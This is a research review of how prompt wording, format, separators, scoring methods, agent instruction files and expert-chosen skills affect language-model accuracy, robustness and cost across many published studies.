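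Adding "Wait" after the change tests the effect of doubt more directly. On the logic problems, it raised robustness by 3 percentage points on average after an early paraphrase, and by almost nothing after a late one. When the early change was instead the start of an unrelated chain of thought, "Wait" raised robustness by 21 points. The test used only problems that the models had already solved, so it doesn't measure how much doubt helps on problems they usually get wrong.

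### Training with a "be brief" instruction

One result seems to contradict the case for keeping checks. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used instructions to train Qwen3-8B, then tested it without them. One copy of the model, the student, answered a problem with no instruction, and a second copy, the teacher, read the same answer with an instruction in its prompt. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The student therefore learned from its own answers rather than from brief answers written by the teacher.

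The table shows the average gain across three competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). The untrained model averaged about 20% on them.

| What the teacher saw | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| An instruction to cut unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly | 17.5 points |
| An instruction to commit to one approach and never backtrack | 16.9 points |
| The correct solution to the problem | 10.6 points |
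| An instruction to question every step | 1.7 points |

An instruction against backtracking produced ten times the gain of an instruction to question every step. Hao and colleagues suggest that the successful instructions worked by making the teacher more certain of each token. They measured certainty by entropy, which is low when a model favours one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The instructions to be brief and to commit to one approach lowered the teacher's entropy substantially, while the correct solutions and the instruction to question every step hardly changed it.

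The experiment doesn't show that brief reasoning is more accurate, because the paper gives no answer lengths for these models. The trained model may have written less, or just as much with less wavering. Training also raised scores substantially when the teacher was given solutions to unrelated problems, so the gain doesn't depend on brevity. Hao and colleagues' main experiments also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, and in that mode a model may do few useful checks that shorter reasoning could remove.

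## Changes of wording and format

The wording or format of a prompt can vary without changing its meaning, as when a dash replaces a colon. If examples and fuller instructions make a model more predictable, adding them should reduce the effect of these changes. Researchers have found that scores on equivalent prompts can differ by more than 70 points, but they disagree about how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

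### How FormatSpread works

Sclar and colleagues measured the spread with a program called FormatSpread, which splits a task's existing format, such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", into parts. "Passage" and "Answer" are descriptors, the colon and space after each one form a separator, and the double bar joins the two fields. A set of rules, called a grammar, lists the alternatives for each part. A separator might become a dash, a descriptor might appear in capitals, and a list of options might use I, II, III instead of A, B, C.

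Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields and descriptors in the same arrangement. The grammar never swaps a descriptor for a synonym, since "Text" may not mean quite the same as "Passage". It also rules out combinations people are unlikely to write, such as a line break after each descriptor when both fields share a line.

The program then looks for the best and worst formats. Testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions each would take 800,000 answers, so Sclar and colleagues set a budget and treat the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and each correct answer is a payout. The program keeps a range of plausible accuracies for every format. If a format has produced 14 correct answers out of 20, and the program began with no expectation, its accuracy is probably about 68%, give or take 10 points. The search has five steps:

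1. Draw a random accuracy for each format from its plausible range.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Update that format's range, and repeat until half the budget is gone.
4. Spend the other half in the same way, testing the format with the lowest draw each time.
5. Subtract the lowest accuracy found from the highest.

This method, called Thompson sampling, wastes few answers on formats that are clearly average. With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, it came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the budget equally among the formats came within 4 points.

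Sclar and colleagues tested how prompt format affects accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models. With only ten formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The often-quoted maximum of 76 points was for LLaMA-2-13B, but a search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B. GPT-3.5, also tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

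Small edits could have large effects. In one task, the model has to say which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involves. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so 4% suggests that the format with colons pushed the model towards particular wrong labels.

A user can't easily improve a format one small edit at a time. Two successive edits moved accuracy in the same direction in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points under a different format.

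### JSON for one model, Markdown for another

Larger changes of format matter too. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same prompts written in plain text, in Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and in JSON and YAML (which put content in named fields). The tests used two 2023 versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

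On MMLU, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 59.7% with JSON and 50.0% with Markdown, its worst format. Both versions of GPT-4 scored higher with Markdown than with JSON (81.2% versus 73.9%, and 81.3% versus 77.8%). Testing only with JSON would therefore have understated GPT-4's lead.

He et al. conclude that larger models are less sensitive to format. Their MMLU results support this, but the largest drop they report is for a version of GPT-4, which scored 76.2% on the programming test HumanEval with plain text and 22.0% with JSON. The newer GPT-4 version varied by less than 4 points on the same test. Since the older version solved three quarters of the problems with plain text, its low JSON score probably doesn't reflect a lack of programming ability. The JSON prompt may have led it to write code in a form that the test couldn't run.

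They also report that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of MMLU questions under Markdown and JSON. This figure probably reflects differences in how the model phrased its answers as well as in which options it chose. If only the chosen options were compared, agreement would almost certainly be higher, because with accuracies of 50% and 60%, even two unrelated sets of answers would both be right on about 30% of questions.

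### One character between examples

A prompt with several examples needs a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator and changed nothing else. The table gives their results on MMLU.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 18 points |
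| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 23 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 29 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 46 points |

The choice of separator could put any of the three smaller models in first place. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family but was about as sensitive to the separator on this test.

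The spread for GPT-4o makes its typical behaviour look worse than it is. The model averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance around that average. The effect also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads for the four open models were between 2 and 10 points.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

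In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models and a wider range of changes. They introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In checks by people and a model, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed for the answer.

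The table shows how much the worst change of each kind lowered accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice tests with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

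These drops are much smaller than the well-known maximum figures, partly because they are averages over tests. They still overstate the harm from a typical change because they compare the original score with the worst of several, which would usually be lower even if the differences were random. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and had the models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

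A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the instability, because two models with almost equal scores can easily swap places. Rankings before and after padding with quotation marks or line breaks still agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the wording and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Let p be the share of wordings under which a model answers a given question correctly, and A its accuracy over all questions and wordings. Then:

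share due to wording = average of p × (1 − p) ÷ [A × (1 − A)]

Changes of wording can alter many of a model's individual answers without altering its accuracy. Suppose a model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, always misses 10, and gets each of the other 10 right under half of the wordings. Its overall accuracy is 85%, and wording accounts for (0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.85 × 0.15), or about 20%, of the variance in correctness. But if each wording produces five right answers among those 10 questions, accuracy is 85% under every wording and the spread is zero.

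Romanou and colleagues put this share at roughly half for most of the open models and at more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so the figures also include any randomness in the answers.

### Format in very long prompts

Format may matter more when the prompt is long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) generated a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. He gave five models extracts of different lengths, with the same facts presented in four formats, and asked for single facts, such as the name of a star.

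Up to about 64,000 tokens, accuracy was close to 100% in every format. The table shows what happened in longer extracts.

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
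| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Each score comes from 20 questions asked three times. Haiku's 48-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but Sonnet's 20-point gap at the greatest length is a difference of about four questions, and Gemini's gaps are differences of about one. The evidence that the best format reverses between models is therefore weaker than it looks from the percentages.

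Length can't explain Haiku's poor result with plain text, because the plain version was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table. Three quarters of Sonnet's wrong answers with Markdown at 512,000 tokens were statements that the information was insufficient, so the format may have affected whether it attempted an answer more than whether it could find the fact.

### A 10-point spread without any change in reasoning

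All these figures depend on a program or person deciding which answers are right. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions under two formats and reaches the same conclusions both times, 80 of them right. Under one format, the scoring program can read every answer, and measured accuracy is 80%. Under the other, the model writes "It must be the second option" for 10 of its right answers, but the program accepts only the letter B. It marks those 10 wrong, and measured accuracy falls to 70%.

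The spread is 10 points, although the reasoning is identical. If the 10 parse failures were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, only 8 would affect right ones, and the spread would be 8 points. In general:

measured accuracy = share of answers the program can read × accuracy among those answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They gave seven models questions from six tests, each under 12 templates that varied the wording of the instruction and the form of the answer. They scored the responses with the usual automatic methods and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

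The usual way to score a multiple-choice test is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and count the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. But if the model was about to write "The answer is B", it may give all the option letters a tiny probability as the next token, and small differences between them may be weak evidence of which option it would have chosen.

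On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B scored from 25% to 90% under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but this must be an error, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.

The judge also made rankings steadier. The table shows the average correlation between rankings of the same four open models under different templates.

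| Test | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline correlations with the judge are higher, reaching 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but they include three commercial models that the usual method couldn't score. Adding models of clearly different ability makes any ranking more stable, so the comparison above is fairer.

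A program can also score answers reliably. On MATH, where the usual program can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was 0.96 whether the program or a model scored the answers.

People then checked the answers to 50 questions per test, and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Across all six tests, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that templates matter little. Correctness varied with the template for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. These changes must largely have cancelled out in the total scores, as in the invented case with ten unstable questions.

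This probably casts some doubt on the larger spreads in the separator study. The study's average scores on ARC-Challenge were 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B, while the same two models scored 83% and 90% with the judge. Su and colleagues say their procedure wasn't designed to obtain the best scores, and other details differed, but a gap that large suggests that the procedure missed many questions the models could answer.

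The scoring method also affected how sensitive accuracy was to small edits in the FormatSpread experiments. A single small edit changed accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the program looked for the exact answer at the start of the output, but in only 11% when it compared probabilities.

Hua and colleagues tested only paraphrased templates, not typos or padding. Romanou and colleagues also found paraphrases nearly harmless, except to GPT-5, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

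### When software has to read the answer

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) counted parse failures directly. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tests, with five attempts per question under each of five templates, for a total of 140,000 outputs. The templates specified different answer formats, including a bare answer, JSON, and lines with named fields. The table shows the spread in accuracy and in the share of readable answers, both averaged over the tests.

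| Model | Spread in accuracy | Spread in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 points | 97 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 points | 74 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22 points | 28 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When the template asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with a code fence, a line of symbols that marks the start of program code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and accuracy was 0.7%.

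Mehta found a strong correlation between readability and accuracy (0.83), but part of it arises because unreadable answers count as wrong. The result for Qwen2.5-72B is more informative. Almost all of its answers were readable under every template, and its accuracy varied very little. But this is only one model, and the largest in the study.

Some of the failures may have come from the experiment's limit of 24 tokens on every output. The limit applied even when the template included an instruction to reason before answering, so an output could end before it reached an answer.

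A code fence hardly matters to a person reading the answers, but it can stop software from reading them. If a shop's software has to copy an order number from the output, 10 unreadable answers in 100 mean 10 orders that don't go through, even if the model found the right number each time. Repeating the failed calls would increase the average number of calls by 11% if failures were independent, but a model that nearly always adds a code fence will probably add it again. At Phi-4's rate, the software would need about 36 attempts per readable answer.

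The shop can make its program ignore the fence, or use a setting that restricts the model to valid JSON. Mehta recommends such settings where the format is strict but didn't test them. The shop could also use a second model to read the answers, but that adds cost and its own errors.

### Judges that change their minds

A model that judges which answers are right should give the same verdict however the request is worded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judging models and 880 items. Two of the instructions, for example, were "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes-or-no answer.

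Because a model may contradict itself even when the instruction stays the same, the researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged. They define the effect of rewording as:

effect = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two identical requests

One Claude Sonnet model gave the same verdict on 99.0% of the factual statements when given the same request again and on 95.2% when given a reworded one, an effect of −3.8 points. The table shows averages over the judges that gave the same verdict on at least 90% of repeated requests.

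| What the judge had to do | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues treated their results as related evidence. After that correction, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points. They acknowledge that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions ask for the same judgement. A model might reasonably treat "accurate" as slightly stricter than "factually correct".

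The paper is written partly as a reply to Hua and colleagues, but it doesn't overturn their result. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which makes the task much easier than deciding from memory whether a statement is true. They also kept the judge's instruction almost the same throughout each test, so the judge's sensitivity to wording couldn't have created or hidden differences between the 12 templates. A different instruction could still have raised or lowered all the scores together, which matters when comparing studies that worded the judge's task differently.

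### Competence and consistency

Even with reliable scoring, a model's answers vary more on some tasks than on others. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that the variation depends mostly on how well the model can do the task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that varied the wording, the examples, the amount of random noise in the prompt and the temperature. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

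Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they gave the same answer in all configurations for 81% to 94% of them. If their errors had fallen at random across configurations, the figure would have been 33% to 54%, so the models mostly failed on the same few reviews each time.

This result helps explain why spreads differ so much between studies, but robustness doesn't depend on accuracy alone. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in accuracy, yet the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. Romanou and colleagues report that GPT-5 had high accuracy on the original questions but lost more accuracy on average than Qwen3-32B when they altered the prompts.

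The 24 configurations also differed in the number of examples. In an analysis of variance, configuration choices like this had only a minor effect on accuracy. This is evidence against a large average benefit from adding examples, but examples could still make a model more or less sensitive to a stray space without changing its average score.

### Whether examples or instructions narrow the spread

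Adding examples doesn't reliably narrow the spread. In the FormatSpread experiments with LLaMA-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one example in the prompt, and at least 31 points with five. The largest spread fell slightly, from 88 points to 84.

Su and colleagues increased the number of examples from two to ten on a task that sorts bank customers' requests into categories. The separator still mattered, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 20% to 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. They had replaced the category names with codes, so the model could learn their meanings only from the examples. A separator that blurred the boundaries between examples would therefore reduce accuracy more than usual on this task.

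Neither of those comparisons includes a prompt with no examples. Romanou and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples and found mixed results. When prompts were padded with quotation marks or line breaks, examples made the rankings of the open models more stable, raising the correlation from between 0.63 and 0.67 to 0.73. But padding could also lower accuracy more when the prompt contained examples, by up to 27%. Examples also need a separator between them, which can be chosen badly.

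Instructions have worked better when they cleared up a specific uncertainty. Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the character that separated the examples. On MMLU, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over the separators from 49.7% to 63.9%, close to the 65.0% it had scored with its best separator without the line. The low scores must have risen a great deal, which suggests that the choice of separator mattered less, although they report only the averages. The same line raised Llama-3.1-8B's average by only 3 points on MMLU but by 28 on a test of common sense.

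Adding more instructions, however, made one of five models more sensitive to format. In another experiment, Eliav asked models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as words to avoid. With 10 rules, Markdown and plain text gave nearly the same results. With 40, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of following the rules was 18 points lower when they were written as prose than in plain text. The other four models showed almost no difference, so they had little sensitivity for longer instructions to reduce.

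Adding rules also made it harder to follow all of them. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules. With 80 rules it never obeyed them all, although it would have done so in about 60% of essays if the rules were equally hard and independent of each other.

Asking for a chain of thought helps only a little. When the question had typos, missing words or extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points without a chain of thought and 2.4 with one.

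When unreadable answers cause the spread, an example of the required form can help, as it did with the GSM8K scoring error. An explicit instruction may not be enough. Mehta's JSON template included an instruction not to use Markdown, but Phi-4 still added a Markdown code fence in most cases.

Application developers can avoid much of the problem by testing a few formats on real questions and keeping the one that works. Sclar and colleagues consider this a sound choice for a system that always uses the same prompt. Developers need to repeat the test when the model changes, because a format chosen for GPT-3.5 could have been the worst for GPT-4.

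## Instruction files and skills given to software agents

A software agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that lets it act on a computer. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then outputs its next command. Each such exchange is a step, and one task can take dozens. Most of the prompts in the studies above led to a single answer, so trials with agents better show how guides affect long, realistic tasks.

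Agents receive two main kinds of guide: instruction files and skills. An instruction file is a text file in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. It is usually called AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. The harness normally adds it to the prompt. A typical file describes how the project is organised, which commands build and test it, and what style new code should follow.

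A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as making pivot tables in Excel. It must contain a file called SKILL.md and may also hold scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent starts with a short description of each skill and can open the ones it needs.

In the trials below, instruction files made little measurable difference to success, while skills chosen by experts often raised it substantially. Both raised costs for some agents and lowered them for others.

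### No file, a model's file or the developers' file

Companies that make coding agents recommend instruction files. Like the advice against giving examples to reasoning models, this recommendation came with few published measurements. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026, since revised), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task was to fix a bug or add a feature, and a set of tests checked whether the agent's code worked. Every agent attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with a file written by a model, and once with the developers' own file (641 words on average). The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

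| Agent and model | No file | Model-written file | Developer-written file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2, but neither change is statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files is 0.21, which implies a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so their true average effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The developers' files did better than the model-written ones by 4 points (p = 0.038), which the paper reports as 7% in relative terms.

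The evidence on cost is clearer. Agents took three or four more steps per task with either kind of file, and average cost rose by 23% with model-written files and 19% with the developers' files. The paper gives 19% as the largest increase for the developers' files, but its own figures show a 42% increase for GPT-5.2. On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from popular Python projects, model-written files raised cost by 20% and barely changed the success rate.

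The text of the file accounts for very little of this increase in cost. A file of 641 words is about 850 tokens, and an agent that takes 45 steps processes it 45 times, or about 38,000 tokens in total. That costs less than one cent at the cached rate for Claude Opus 5.5 given earlier, whereas Claude Code's cost with the older Sonnet 4.5 rose by 15 cents.

Most of the increase must therefore come from extra work. With a file, agents ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They also followed specific instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the advice on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% and its success rate hardly changed.

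Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. One likely reason is that the project's other documentation already contained the same information. After the researchers deleted that documentation, instruction files written by a model raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents they retested. An instruction file may therefore be more useful in a poorly documented project.

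Describing the task in more detail had a much larger effect. On the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers replaced the original problem reports with fuller ones that a model had written after seeing the correct fix. Without an instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The researchers told the model not to reveal the solution, but seeing the fix may still have made its descriptions unusually helpful.

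### What a bound of 10 to 15 points allows

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reports a smaller experiment that also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ran on 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 ran on 17. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times with no guide, three times with the instruction file in its prompt, and three times with a set of topic pages it could open when needed, making 288 scored runs in total.

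Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs with no guide and 55.6% with either the instruction file or the topic pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8% of runs with no guide, 56.9% with the instruction file and 52.9% with the topic pages.

Khatri used an equivalence test to estimate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. The test checks whether the whole plausible range for a difference lies within a chosen margin. The 95% range for every comparison lay within 10 percentage points of zero for Claude Code and within 15 for Codex. These margins still allow effects that would matter in practice, such as a file raising Claude Code's success rate from 53% to 62% or lowering it to 44%.

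Even this bound is less secure than it sounds, so Khatri calls it descriptive. In Khatri's simulations, the experiment detected a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting an effect of 10 points would take about 120 to 200 tasks. The calculated range is narrow because most tasks were either too easy or too hard for the guide to make a difference. A task that an agent always fails adds a difference of exactly zero, which narrows the range without providing evidence about tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

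Khatri explains the result by arguing that agents failed because they lacked engineering skill, not facts about the project. In one case, an agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. When Khatri reran two near misses, the instruction file never made the agent pass a task it had always failed. On the login task, Claude Code passed two of three runs with no guide, one with the instruction file and none with the topic pages, but these are too few runs to show that the guidance did harm.

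### Why one study found shorter run times

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the finding that instruction files raise costs. It tested Codex with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 small changes in ten repositories, with and without the existing AGENTS.md file. With the file, median run time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and median output from 2,925 tokens to 2,440. Both differences are statistically significant.

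The average amount of input also fell slightly. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and cached input costs 5% of the normal price, the average cost per task would fall by about 13%.

Khatri suggests that the results may differ because the January study used a Codex agent and the February study used Claude. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested four agents in the February study, and only one was Claude Code. Another was Codex with GPT-5.2, a close relative of the January model, and its cost rose.

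The studies conflict partly because they use different measures. Cost in dollars includes the input that an agent rereads at each step, which run time and output tokens don't capture directly. But the choice of measure doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 wrote 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files in the February study, while output fell in the January study.

The difference in tasks probably matters more. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, whereas changes in the February study averaged 119 lines and the largest had nearly 2,000. An instruction to test thoroughly may add much more work to a large change than to a small one. Lulla and colleagues also included only instruction files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suspect that these descriptions saved the agent some exploration, although the February study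 found no sign of this.

The contents of an instruction file can directly affect run time. The file for opshin, a compiler that is one of Khatri's projects, includes a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its run time fell by 23%. These results come from only five tasks and could be due to chance, but the warning is a plausible explanation. On another project, Claude Code took slightly longer with a guide, and Codex's overall run time and output changed by less than 4%.

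The January result also doesn't establish a gain in efficiency as defined here, because nobody tested whether the agent's code worked. Lulla and colleagues inspected 50 outputs to confirm that they were substantial attempts at the task, but a run can be short because the agent solved the problem quickly or because it stopped too early. They also didn't compare the results with those from unrelated text of the same length, and added text can shorten a model's reasoning regardless of the text's content.

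### Skills chosen by experts

The results for skills are much more positive. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination ran three times per task, with and without skills that people had selected for that type of task. With skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

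For three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. The table gives the success rates from the June 2026 version of the paper, which differ from those in an earlier version.

| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Skills chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
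| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The chosen skills helped most when they contained a specialised method. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. With a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the functions needed to fit it, they succeeded in 68.5%. In software engineering, which models already know well, the average gain was 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 in natural science.

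These gains probably overstate what an ordinary skill would achieve, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks during construction if skills made no measurable difference on them, and took their skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. They also did not control for the length of the added text, though an unrelated passage of the same length is very unlikely to have produced the gain on the flooding task.

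Skills had mixed effects on cost. Of the ten combinations with known prices, six became cheaper per run and four became more expensive. When success changes too, a more useful figure is the average amount spent for each task solved:

cost per solved task = cost per run ÷ success rate

When Claude Code ran Opus 4.7 with skills, its cost per run rose from $5.21 to $6.74, but its cost per solved task fell from $12.12 to $11.01. In OpenHands, another harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost per solved task rose with skills from $2.49 to $3.56, even though its success rate rose by 19 points. In the February study, the developers' instruction files raised Claude Code's cost per solved task from $1.57 to $1.85.

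### Long skills, harmful skills and skills the agents wrote

SkillsBench tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points on average, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Skills with short or medium-length instructions added about 20 points, longer ones added 14.5, and the longest added only 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. This is plausible, but the longest group had only five tasks. The comparison is also between different tasks, and complicated tasks may have been given longer skills. A better test would compare a skill with a shortened version of it on the same task.

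On 13 of the 87 tasks, success was lower with skills than without. The researchers examined some of these runs and found skills that led the agent to use a needlessly heavy method, abandon its own better approach, or rely on a tool it couldn't debug. Each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, was a difference of four runs, which could easily be chance. Skills may well do harm in the ways the researchers found, but the results don't establish that the skills for these 13 tasks lowered success on average.

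The skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8 to 12 points, for reasons that are only partly clear. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened its skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but leaving them unopened shouldn't have lowered success much. Missing runs can account for at most 3 points of the loss. Claude Code also wrote its skills and attempted the task in the same run, and on one task writing the skills used up the time needed for the solution.

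Some of the skills that agents did use contained errors. On a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent had written in its skill that the measurements were in millimetres and had included a script to convert them. In the later session, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The skill chosen by people contained a warning against this assumption. Someone later changed the scoring program to accept the millimetre reading too, so the test may be partly at fault for these failures.

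### Expert skills in operations research

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, found mixed results from giving an agent skills on 107 tasks from operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and staff rosters. The agent wrote a program that produced a plan, and a hidden checker tested whether the plan obeyed every rule and was good enough. They ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on each task three times, once with no skills, once with four general skills, and once with nine skills written by experts. None of the skills contained information about particular tasks.

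| Difficulty | No skills | General skills | Expert skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (32 tasks) | 62.5% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| Medium (41 tasks) | 39.0% | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| Hard (34 tasks) | 17.6% | 20.6% | 21.5% |

Expert skills raised success on the hard tasks but lowered it on the others, and across the whole set, more tasks went from pass to fail than from fail to pass. On the hard tasks, the share of plans that obeyed every rule also rose from 24% to 35%, though many of these plans still weren't good enough to pass. The researchers suggest that the skills helped the agent avoid basic errors on hard problems but added unnecessary work on easy ones.

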